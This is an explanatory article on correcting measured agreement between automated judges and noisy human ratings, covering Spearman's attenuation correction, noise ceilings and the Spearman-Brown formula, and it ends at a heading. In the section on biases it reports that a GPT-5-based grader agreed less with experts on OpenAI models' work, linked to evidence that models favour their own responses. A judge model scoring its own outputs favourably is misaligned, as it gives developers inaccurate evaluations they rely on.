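# Correcting the measured agreement between automated judges and human raters for rater unreliability

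## Why noisy human ratings make a judge look worse than it is

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's work, and they check the grading model against human ratings. Those ratings are noisy because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Some of the measured disagreement between model and human therefore comes from noise in the human ratings. Correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is meant to adjust for this by estimating how strongly two things would correlate if both were measured without random error.

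An automated judge is a model, usually a language model, that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Each thing it rates is called an item, which may be an answer, an essay, or a pair of answers to compare. A reward model does a similar job during training. It learns from human preferences to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train other models or to choose among their outputs.

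Automated judges are attractive largely because human ratings take so long to collect. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from 44 occupations, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. Medicine has the same problem, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from about three years that used a language model as a judge in healthcare. Some judges score one output against a rubric (a written list of criteria), some pick the better of two, and others check a text against a reference or attach a safety label.

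### How researchers check a judge

To validate a judge, researchers collect human ratings on a sample of items, run the judge on the same items and compare. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, expresses how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores any constant difference between them, so a judge that marks every essay five points too high can still correlate perfectly with the human marks. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two sources give the same label or prefer the same answer. Here luck gets in the way: if two raters each pass nine answers in ten without reading them, they will agree on 82% of the answers. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

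kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In one study that Li and colleagues cover, the agreement rate was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

Reward models go through the same kind of check. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.602 between human scores on mathematics problems and those of a process reward model, which scores the reasoning in a solution. This was close to the 0.639 of a language-model judge. The reward model in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reached 77.11% accuracy on 450 labels. The researchers had reviewed these labels by hand before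 the test and changed 46 of them. Without those changes, about a tenth of the labels used to grade the model would have been wrong in the researchers' own judgment.

Across the healthcare studies that reported such figures, agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94. A correlation of 0.40 could mean that the judge is poor, but it could also reflect disagreement among the experts. Li and colleagues find the low correlations mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical text rated on several dimensions at once, where one would expect experts to differ most. They mention one judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

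The usual measures treat the human label as the truth, so they cannot distinguish a bad judge from a bad label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated against an imperfect label measure how well the judge matches the annotator, not how often it is right. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) makes the same criticism of a weighted form of kappa common in automated marking. This measure penalizes the AI grader for every departure from the human score, no matter how inaccurate that score is.

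### A rating as a true score plus error

In 1888 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed to treat the marking of essays the way astronomers treated the sighting of planets. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, quotes his suggestion to take "the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment" and to count deviations from that mean as errors. Spearman's 1904 paper turned the idea into a method. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits it with the fundamental statements of what psychologists now know as classical test theory, whose central equation is

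X = T + E

In the model X = T + E, X is the rating someone gives, T is the true score and E is the error. Brennan (2021) calls the model deceptively simple because nobody can observe T or E. The true score is defined as the average rating an item would receive over endless repetitions of a stated rating procedure. The error is the difference between X and T, so it averages zero over those repetitions.

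In this theory, an essay's true score need not be the correct rating. If everyone in the pool of raters overrates long essays, then long essays have high true scores. The true score also depends on the rating procedure as well as the essay, so new instructions or a new pool of raters can give the same essay a different true score.

Ratings of different items vary partly because the items differ and partly because of error. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures that spread, and since error has no correlation with the true score, the two parts simply add up. The variance of the ratings equals the variance of the true scores plus the error variance. Reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

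reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed ratings

Reliability runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no random error). Researchers can't observe the true scores, so they estimate reliability from items with two or more independent ratings. If the errors in two ratings are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability. It is harder than it looks to decide whether the second rating should come from the same person or a different one.

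### Eight essays with two ratings each

Here are invented marks out of 100 for eight essays. The errors in each column of ratings average exactly zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores and with the errors in the other column, as the theory implies for a very large sample.

| Essay | True score | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 74 | 72 |
| B | 65 | 58 | 64 |
| C | 63 | 58 | 66 |
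| D | 61 | 66 | 54 |
| E | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| F | 57 | 60 | 58 |
| G | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| H | 53 | 52 | 60 |

The true scores have a variance of 21, and so do the errors in each column. Each set of ratings therefore has a variance of 42 and a reliability of 0.5, and the two sets correlate at 0.5.

A judge that gives every essay exactly its true score is as accurate as a judge can be. Yet it does not match the first rating on any essay, and its scores correlate with the first ratings at only 0.71. With a pass mark of 60, it disagrees with the first rating about whether three of the eight essays (B, C and F) pass, for a kappa of 0.25. A researcher who had only the first ratings would call this judge mediocre. Averaging the two ratings of each essay would raise the correlation to 0.82, even though the judge's scores stay the same.

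This lowering of a correlation by random error is called attenuation. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores, which measures how far they move together, divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). Random errors in the human ratings do not move with the judge's scores, so they add nothing to the covariance. But they do spread the ratings out, which increases the ratings' standard deviation and lowers the correlation. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the result in a few lines. Labelling eight thousand such essays would make the estimate of 0.71 more precise but would not raise it. If the judge's own scores vary at random from run to run, that lowers the correlation further.

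The perfect judge correlates with the first human rating more strongly than the second human rating does, at only 0.5, because the second rating has its own error and the judge has none. So a judge that agrees with people only as well as they agree with each other may still be some way from perfect.

### How noisy the ratings are in practice

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), where people rated a model's interpretations for use in qualitative research, single ratings had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55 on the three criteria. Reliability was lower, at 0.367, in *SteuerLLM* (2026), where three evaluators with a background in tax law graded 20 statements and agreed unanimously on 3 of them. The automated grader still correlated well with the average of the human scores, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau)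 of 0.718 over 59 statements. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the disagreement between evaluators was random and averaging removed some of it.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people, and of 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge on the same items. The paper attributes the low figures more to ambiguous labels than to any systematic failure of the judge. That may well be right, but the overlap had only 30 items, and a perfect judge's kappa with people ought to have been well above the kappa between two people. In other studies, the judge agreed with people slightly less than people agreed with each other. The automated grader of Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with experts at a rate of 65.7%, while experts agreed with each other at a rate of 70.8% (a tie against a win counts as half an agreement). The corresponding figures in *EUDAIMONIA*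 (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, are 86.7% and 88.9%.

When human raters agree almost perfectly, noise in their ratings explains little of a judge's disagreement with them. *MKA* (2026) uses rubrics with objective checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance, and human raters agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. The automated judge agreed with them on 96.2%, and human noise can account for almost none of that shortfall. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so any large gap between the judge and the annotators would also come mainly from the judge.

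Noise lowers a judge's raw agreement with human raters, but it can also make the judge look better than it is when that agreement is compared with the agreement between humans. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked at a dataset in which five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another. On a chance-corrected measure, the people agreed with each other at 0.70 and a language model agreed with the human majority at 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. On the items where all five people had agreed, the model's figure was 0.83 and the human figure was, by selection, 1. The comparison favours the model on disputed items because when two people disagree, even a random label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other. In the essay example, noise lowered the perfect judge's correlation from 1 to 0.71, but it lowered the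 correlation between the two human ratings further, from 1 to 0.5.

### Errors that do not average out

All of this concerns random error, which changes when someone repeats the rating, whereas a consistent bias stays the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but wrong. Judges have such biases too, such as a preference for the first answer or the longer one, and two judges that share a bias can agree closely. The grader in *GDPval*, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Repeating the rating does not expose a bias, and averaging does not reduce it. Swapping the order of two answers does expose a preference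 for the first, because the two verdicts then conflict. When all the human raters share a bias, it is part of the true score, so a judge that reproduces it agrees better with them.

### Working backwards

If a perfect judge scores 0.71 against ratings with a reliability of 0.5, then someone who observes the 0.71 and knows the 0.5 ought to be able to work back to 1. Spearman's formula does this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The arithmetic is easy. The essays, however, came with their true scores printed beside them and with errors that behaved perfectly, and real ratings offer neither. Under what conditions, then, can one calculate the lost agreement back? The answer depends on five assumptions:

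1. The target has a definition. "True human judgement" is not a quantity until someone says which people, with which instructions, the average runs over.
2. The reliability matches that target. How well one rater reproduces her own marks a week later is the wrong number if the target is what raters in general think.
3. The errors are independent, both between the ratings that go into the reliability and between the human raters and the judge.
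4. The scale suits the model. True score plus random error is a natural description of marks out of 100, and a much less natural one of pass/fail labels or a choice between two answers.
5. All the numbers describe one population of items. A reliability from essays that range from dreadful to brilliant does not carry over to a set of essays that are all about equally good.

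## The correction formula and the noise ceiling

Spearman's formula follows from a few lines of algebra once we model the judge's score the same way as the human rating. A human rating is X = T + E, as before. A judge's score is J = S + F, where S is the average score the judge would give an item over infinitely many runs, and F is the deviation of a particular run from that average. The model does not assume that S resembles T. The correction is meant to estimate the correlation between S and T, neither of which can be observed.

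In a hypothetical example, a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with the ratings of one human per item. The human ratings have a reliability of 0.50, and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.90 because they change little from run to run.

### From the model to the formula

X and J each have two parts, so their covariance has four:

cov(X, J) = cov(T, S) + cov(T, F) + cov(E, S) + cov(E, F)

Only cov(T, S) reflects agreement about the items. The formula assumes independent errors so that the other three terms are zero. The term cov(T, F) is zero if the judge's run-to-run noise is unrelated to item quality, and cov(E, F) is zero if human errors are unrelated to that noise. The main concern is cov(E, S). Suppose the person who labeled the sample favors long answers but the wider pool of raters does not. That preference is part of E, and if the judge also favors long answers, cov(E, S) is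 positive and inflates the corrected correlation.

With those three terms gone, dividing by the standard deviations (sd) gives the observed correlation:

r(X, J) = cov(T, S) / [sd(X) × sd(J)]

Multiplying top and bottom by sd(T) × sd(S) brings in the correlation between T and S:

r(X, J) = r(T, S) × [sd(T) / sd(X)] × [sd(S) / sd(J)]

By definition, sd(T) / sd(X) is the square root of the human reliability. The same goes for the judge. So

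r(X, J) = r(T, S) × √(reliability of X) × √(reliability of J)

and therefore

r(T, S) = r(X, J) / √(reliability of X × reliability of J)

The other four assumptions are easier to miss. Writing X = T + E assumes that there is a definite target and that errors add on the scale used. Replacing sd(T) / sd(X) with the square root of a reliability assumes that the reliability describes the same T, which means the same kind of raters under the same instructions. It also assumes the same spread of T, which means the same population of items. Anyone who takes a reliability from another study makes both of these last two assumptions.

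Independence also matters when estimating reliability from two ratings of each item. If a rater remembers her first rating and repeats it, the reliability estimate will be too high and the correction too small.

*Disattenuation magic* (Del Giudice, 2024) reproduces the page on which Spearman set this out. Spearman called for "two or more independent series of observations" of each thing. Two series on each side give four correlations between the sides, and he put their average in the numerator. He also noticed that the ordinary average gives the wrong answer when one series is much more accurate than the other. Suppose one rater has a reliability of 0.80 and another has 0.20. They correlate with each other at √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40. A perfect judge correlates at 0.89 with the good rater and 0.45 with the bad one, an average of 0.67. Dividing that by √0.40 gives a corrected correlation of 1.06,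 which is impossible. Spearman's remedy was the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which here is 0.63 and gives exactly 1.

### Why the divisor is a geometric mean

The divisor in the formula is also a geometric mean of the two reliabilities. In the example it is √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.67. Noise in each set of scores shrinks the correlation by the square root of that set's reliability, and the two factors multiply. They are square roots because reliability is a ratio of variances, while a correlation has standard deviations in its denominator.

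If S and T were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be 0.67. The divisor is therefore the highest correlation that two measures this noisy could show, and the corrected correlation is the share of that maximum that the judge reached. An ordinary average of the reliabilities would not give this maximum. If the human ratings were pure noise, with a reliability of 0, no judge's scores could correlate with them, however consistent the judge was. The geometric mean would correctly be 0, while the ordinary average would be 0.45.

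### One correction or two

In the example, dividing by the human root alone gives 0.50 / 0.71 = 0.71. This single correction estimates r(T, J), how well one run of the judge tracks the true score. Dividing by both roots gives 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75. This double correction estimates r(T, S), how well the judge would track the true score if its own noise were also averaged away.

A developer who runs the judge once per item gets its noise in every score, so the relevant figure is 0.71. Moss gives the general reason in *Correction for attenuation*: a correlation measures how well one variable predicts another, and someone predicting a true score from an observed score has only the observed score to use. The double correction is better suited to diagnosis. Averaging three runs of this judge would raise 0.71 to about 0.73, and averaging endless runs would raise it to 0.75. The remaining gap between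 0.75 and 1 is stable disagreement with people.

Researchers have used both forms of the correction. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the double correction to the correlation between an information measure for a task and a judge's accuracy on it. The aim was to test whether the two quantities are related at all, so noise in either was only a nuisance. The paper notes that the formula is exact for Pearson correlations but approximate for rank correlations, which many judge studies report. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which derives depression and anxiety scores from people's language, corrects only for noise in the clinical questionnaires. The paper's reason is that the reliability of a computational measure is uncertain, and correcting for it could inflate the result.

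That caution is warranted because people call more than one number a judge's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the elements of a yes/no rubric vary together across a set of responses. In its example the coefficient is 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would also get 0.52 on the same responses, so the coefficient mostly describes the responses. Using 0.52 instead of 0.90 in the running example would give a double-corrected value of 0.98, making a middling judge look nearly perfect. The reliability that belongs in the formula comes from running the judge again on the same items.

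By that measure, many judges are very steady. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.977 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over three runs at temperature 0, which minimizes random variation in a model's output. With a judge that reliable, the two corrections differ by less than 0.01 in the example. Steadiness depends on the temperature, however. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

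A judge can be consistent and still score badly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes its essay judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". The cheaper judges had run-to-run coefficients of 0.90 to 1.00 at temperature 0, so their problem was in S and the double correction could hardly improve their figures.

### Averaging four raters

Human noise usually offers far more to gain. Averaging n independent ratings of an item leaves its true score alone and divides the error variance by n. If one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has

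reliability = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. For four raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.50, it gives a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.80.

This turns the corrected correlation into a prediction. If one run of the judge correlates with the true score at 0.71, it should correlate with the four-rater average at 0.71 × √0.80 = 0.63. The measured correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.63 because the labels are better, with no change to the judge.

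| Raters averaged per item | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation with the judge | Highest correlation any judge could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Someone who doubts the corrected 0.71 can therefore collect three more ratings per item and correlate the judge's scores with the average of all four. Suppose the correlation rises only to 0.52. If the new raters agree with the judge about as well as the old one did, then the raters agree with each other at about 0.90 on these items. In that case there was little noise to correct for, and the reliability of 0.50 was wrong. It may have been estimated from different items or from a different kind of rater.

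However, this check tests the prediction only when it uses new raters. The judge's covariance with the average of four raters is the average of its covariances with each of them. So if the same four people supplied both figures of 0.50 (their average correlation with the judge and their average correlation with each other), and their ratings have equal variance, then 0.63 follows by arithmetic. Even with new raters, the check will not reveal a bias that all the raters share.

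A more common mistake is to mix up the two reliabilities. A researcher who correlates the judge with the four-rater average, gets 0.63, and divides by the square root of the single-rater reliability will report 0.89. The right divisor is the square root of the four-rater reliability, √0.80, which gives 0.71 again. When the observed correlation and the reliability come from different numbers of repeats, the procedure in *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to put both on the same number of repeats before dividing.

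Any reliability estimate that is too low causes the same overcorrection. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the correlations between questionnaire scales in people with those in language models, and corrects only the human correlations. The reliability estimates for 16 short subscales were too low, so the correction raised the human correlations too much and made the models' correlations look weaker by comparison.

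### The noise ceiling

Now take a judge that returns the true score every time, so that S = T and F = 0. Its covariance with the human ratings is var(T), and its correlation with them is

r(X, T) = var(T) / [sd(X) × sd(T)] = sd(T) / sd(X) = √(reliability of X)

This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor of the true score could reach with the available labels. Its values are in the last column of the table above. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling is the same as applying the single correction, so "71% of the noise ceiling" and "a corrected correlation of 0.71" mean the same thing.

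In the example, the ceiling with one rater per item is 0.71, the same as the judge's corrected correlation. They match because the judge agrees with a rater exactly as well as two raters agree with each other. Each human rating correlates with the true score at √0.50 = 0.71, and so does the judge, which makes the judge equivalent to one more rater from the same pool.

The ceiling can be very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation, and these averages have an estimated reliability of 0.093. That puts the ceiling at about 0.30, so even an excellent judge could have a correlation that looks like failure. The paper presents the figure as context that depends on its assumptions. This caution is justified because the interval it reports for the underlying correlation would put the ceiling between about 0.14 and 0.40, and because the calculation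 mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks sampled from each occupation.

Averaging more ratings per item makes the human scores much more reliable, which raises the ceiling. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties such as colour or pleasantness apply to a word, alone or in a sentence. Across the three conditions, one person's ratings had reliabilities of only 0.24 to 0.40, while eight-person averages had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84, giving ceilings of 0.85 to 0.92. A set of language models correlated with those averages at 0.64 to 0.73, which is 75 to 81% of the ceiling.

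### Essay scoring, and why human agreement is not the limit

In automated essay scoring, researchers have often taken the agreement between two human markers as the most a machine could hope for. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that this puts the limit too low. He works with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure in the field, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. When two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread, QWK is close to their correlation, so ceilings for correlations carry over. (If the means or spreads differ, QWK is lower, since it counts a constant offset as disagreement.)

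In the datasets Uto studies, the label for each essay is the average or sum of two markers' scores. Write ρ₁ for the reliability of one marker and ρ₂ for the reliability of the two-marker label. He derives two ceilings:

theoretical ceiling = √ρ₂

human-like ceiling = √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

The theoretical ceiling, √ρ₂, is the noise ceiling described above, for a model that predicts true scores perfectly. The human-like ceiling, √(ρ₁ × ρ₂), is what a model would reach if its errors were as large as one marker's and independent of the markers' errors. It has the same form as the divisor in Spearman's formula, with the model treated as one more noisy marker. Two human markers correlate with each other at only ρ₁. Averaging makes ρ₂ larger than ρ₁, so ρ₁ is below the human-like ceiling, which is below the theoretical ceiling. A perfect model can exceed the correlation between two markers because, as with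 the eight essays, it has no noise of its own, and because averaging cancels some of the human noise in the label.

Uto tested the formulas on simulated data with 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10 and two markers whose errors he could set. With the largest errors (a standard deviation of 3 points), a model given the true scores reached a QWK of 0.797. His estimate of the theoretical ceiling, calculated from the two markers' scores alone, was 0.806. The QWK between the markers was 0.482, so treating their agreement as the limit would have underestimated it by more than 0.3. The simulation shows that the formulas still work when scores are rounded and the scale is bounded. It doesn't test whether real markers behave like the simulated ones, because Uto gave the simulated markers the independent, equally large errors that the theory requires.

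He then turned to two public datasets. ASAP has eight essay prompts with 723 to 1,805 essays each, and ELLIPSE has essays by learners of English, marked on six traits. Uto trained a scoring model on each, built on the language model BERT, and also quoted results for a stronger published model (NPCR for ASAP, MTAA for ELLIPSE). These are the average QWK values:

| Dataset | Two markers with each other | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | Stronger model |
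|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

By the old yardstick BERT is finished on ASAP, having drawn level with the markers, and on ELLIPSE it has somehow passed the limit. By Uto's ceilings it has not quite caught up with a single marker on either. The stronger models have, and they still have 0.11 to 0.13 to go. (Their figures come from slightly different labels or a different test split, so the last column is only roughly comparable.)

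The correction also changes the comparison between datasets. BERT's average correlation with the labels was 0.759 on ASAP and 0.571 on ELLIPSE. Dividing by the ceilings gives roughly 0.82 and 0.70, so about a third of the apparent difference came from ELLIPSE's noisier labels. BERT still seems to do worse on the learners' essays after the correction.

Uto warns that if markers share a bias, the real ceiling may be lower than his estimate. That holds for a model meant to predict an essay's unbiased quality, but a model that has learned the markers' bias could still reach the estimate.

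The human-like ceiling also helps interpret percentages reported in other studies. Kolling and colleagues describe 100% of the noise ceiling as human-level agreement, but one person with independent errors would reach only √ρ₁ of it, which is 49 to 63% with their reliabilities. Their models reached 75 to 81%, well above a single participant.

### One speaking test, several verdicts

The choice of comparison matters even when the labels are very reliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) tests a system that scored the fluency of 130 short speeches by English learners. The system combines speech-timing measures, such as the share of time spent pausing, with one fluency score from a language model. About 80 trained raters marked every speech. One rater's marks have an estimated reliability of 0.371, which is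 poor, but the average of 80 has a reliability of 0.979.

| Yardstick | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Human-like bar, √(0.371 × 0.979) | 0.60 |
| Average of the individual raters' correlations | 0.62 |
| Median rater | 0.73 |
| Uehara's system | 0.82 |
| Best rater | 0.88 |
| Noise ceiling, √0.979 | 0.99 |

Depending on the comparison, the system is far better than a human, somewhat better, worse, or about five-sixths of the way to perfect. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is 0.62, an average that many individual raters beat. Uehara also reports the harder comparisons and states that the human bar is 0.60 to 0.62, not the corrected 0.83. The gap between the average and the median suggests that some very weak raters pull the average down. The formula for the human-like bar cannot show this because it treats all raters as equally noisy.

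Here the correction raises the measured agreement only from 0.818 to 0.83, because averaging over 80 raters has already removed nearly all the noise. The remaining gap to perfect agreement is mostly due to the system itself.

A corrected correlation c can also be turned into a number of raters. Setting c equal to the root of the Spearman–Brown reliability and solving for n gives

n = c² × (1 − ρ₁) / [ρ₁ × (1 − c²)]

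For the judge in the running example n is 1, as it should be. For Uehara's system it is about 3.7, an approximation because his figures are rank correlations. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measures the same quantity directly, by drawing groups of raters at random and finding how large a group must be to match the judge. Its GPT-5 judge was equivalent to a group of about two raters, and it matched the group average better than 29 of the 36 participants did. Adding raters to a group raised the correlation substantially, but averaging more runs of the judge raised it only a little. One would expect this if most human error is random and most of the judge's error is not.

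*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both the average correlation of one rater with the rest of the group and the square root of the reliability of the group average. Reporting both seems best, because readers can then see whether a model falls short of a typical rater or only of a perfect model.

### A ceiling with noise on both sides

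Some researchers lower the ceiling further to allow for noise in the model. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity*, trained image models to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They estimated human reliability by splitting 25 participants at random into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings, which gave 0.50. Because each group was half the panel, Spearman–Brown with n = 2 raises this to 0.67 for all 25, and the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82.

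They also trained each model ten times from different random starting points and correlated the resulting predictions with each other. These correlations, which measure the models' reliability, ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Combining them with the human reliability of 0.67 gives ceilings of √(0.67 × 0.81) = 0.74 to √(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.78 for a single trained copy. The two best models, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63.

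A joint ceiling fits the question behind the double correction, but it sets a lower bar for less stable models. ResNet152 correlated with people at 0.51 and EfficientNetB3 at 0.50. Measured against the human ceiling of 0.82, ResNet152 is slightly ahead. Measured against the joint ceilings, EfficientNetB3 is ahead, at 67% to 65%, only because its predictions vary more from one training run to the next. These differences are too small to matter in themselves, but the human ceiling is the fairer bar for choosing a model to deploy. ResNet152 also shows that a stable model can be inaccurate, since its reliability of 0.91 tied for the highest of the six models while its prediction error was the largest.

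The double correction is more useful for estimating what averaging could achieve. Averaging infinitely many retrained copies of DenseNet161 would raise its correlation from 0.63 to about 0.63 / √0.90 = 0.66. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged 60 models from all six designs and got a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings. The test images were different, but the gain is larger than removing training noise could explain for any one design. The designs probably make different stable errors, which partly cancel when averaged.

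A model can reach a large share of the noise ceiling by predicting something other than the property being rated. People's authenticity ratings correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality. The predictions of VGG19, another of the models, correlated with authenticity ratings at 0.56, or 68% of the human ceiling. When Re Depaolini and Hasson removed what image quality could explain, that correlation fell to 0.03.

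## Which human judgement is meant, and which reliability matches it

So far the target has been the average opinion of a pool of raters, and reliability has meant how well those raters agree with each other. This suits a judge that replaces a crowd of annotators. But a tool that drafts replies for one editor should please that editor, even if her colleagues would prefer something else, and a tool that marks mathematical proofs should pass the valid ones regardless of anyone's preferences.

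"True human judgement" can mean one rater's stable opinion, which is the average rating she would give an item if she could rate it on infinitely many days without remembering her earlier answers. It can also mean the average opinion of a population, taken over both people and days. Both averages are true scores in classical test theory, but they belong to different rating procedures, so each has its own reliability and its own corrected correlation. A third meaning is the correct answer, but no reliability can turn a correlation with human ratings into a correlation with the correct answer.

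### The parts of a rating

One way to write a rating is

rating = overall average + item quality + rater severity + personal taste + occasion noise

Item quality is how far the pool's average opinion of an item lies above or below the overall average, so it is relative to the pool. Severity is how much higher or lower a rater marks everything. Personal taste is how much more or less she likes a particular item than its quality and her severity would predict, and she would show the same taste next month. Occasion noise is whatever would differ next month, such as the effect of her mood, a slip, or the item she rated just before.

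These parts are uncorrelated deviations from averages, so their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates those variances. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* contrasts it with classical test theory, which has only "a single, undifferentiated random error term". Generalizability theory calls raters and occasions facets, and what counts as error depends on which facets the researcher wants a result to generalize over. A rater's taste is part of the truth if the result only has to hold for the same rater on other days, but it is error if the result has to hold for other raters too.

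Suppose that all raters are equally severe and that the variance of one rater's scores splits like this:

| Part | Share of variance | Target: her stable opinion | Target: the pool's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item quality | 0.5 | truth | truth |
| Personal taste | 0.2 | truth | error |
| Occasion noise | 0.3 | error | error |

When she rates the same items again a month later, quality and taste stay the same but the noise does not, so her two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is her test–retest reliability. Her ratings share only item quality with another rater's, so the inter-rater reliability is 0.5.

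### One correlation, two corrected values

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.42 with one rater's ratings, whose reliability is 0.7 as a measure of her stable opinion and 0.5 as a measure of the pool's opinion. The single correction gives 0.42 / √0.7 = 0.50 for her stable opinion and 0.42 / √0.5 = 0.59 for the pool's. Anyone who reports a corrected correlation has to say whose opinion it refers to.

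The judge tracks the pool better than it tracks the person who supplied all the ratings because her stable opinion includes a personal taste that is unrelated to the judge's scores. Even the pool's exact opinion correlates with hers at only √(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.85, so the judge's correlation of 0.59 with the pool's opinion becomes 0.59 × 0.85 = 0.50 with hers.

Unlike the 0.50, the 0.59 depends on the assumption that the judge's scores are unrelated to this rater's taste. Suppose a developer trained the judge on her earlier ratings and it now reproduces her stable opinion perfectly. Its scores will correlate with her new ratings at √0.7 = 0.84, and dividing by √0.5 gives 1.18, an impossible correlation, when the judge's actual correlation with the pool's opinion is 0.85. If fifty raters had each labelled a fiftieth of the items, the judge could hardly have matched all their tastes, and the correction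 would be safer.

Neither figure measures correctness, because a mistake that the whole pool makes is part of the true score. A judge's corrected correlation with the pool's opinion also only loosely constrains its correlation with correctness. Suppose the pool's opinion correlates with correctness at 0.8. A judge that correlates with the pool's opinion at 0.59 could then correlate with correctness at anything from −0.01 to 0.96, because the rest of the variation in its scores may or may not be related to correctness. To measure the judge's correlation with correctness, a researcher needs correct answers to some of the items, for instance from a proof checker or from running the code. She can then correlate the judge's scores with those answers directly, without using the raters' reliability.

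### More people or more repeats

The split also determines what extra ratings are worth. If the target is the pool's opinion, asking new people averages away both taste and noise, whereas asking the same person again averages away only the noise. With the shares above, these are the reliabilities of the average as a measure of the pool's opinion:

| Ratings per item | All from one rater | Each from a different rater |
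|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Endless | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ratings from two people are more useful than four repeated ratings from one person, unless the automated judge serves only that person, in which case the repeated ratings matter more.

A dataset in which every rater sees every item once cannot supply these figures, because taste and noise appear in it only as a combined total of 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in scoring AI models on benchmarks, where only repeated trials can separate a model's lasting strength on one question from chance. Most datasets of human ratings have no repeats, so their users can estimate inter-rater reliability but have to guess the rest.

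The reliability has to describe labels that raters produced in the same way as the ones used to check the judge. If one rater labels everything, her severity shifts all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change any correlation. Severity matters when different raters label different items. Suppose many raters share out the items at random, and differences in severity add 0.25 to the variance of the labels. The judge's correlation with the labels falls from 0.42 to 0.38. The matching reliability is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40, and dividing the judge's correlation by the square root of that gives 0.59 again. If two raters scored the same hundred items, the correlation between their scores would be 0.50, because it isn't affected by how severe each of them is. Using that as the reliability gives a corrected figure of 0.53, which is too low.

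### Asking the same person twice

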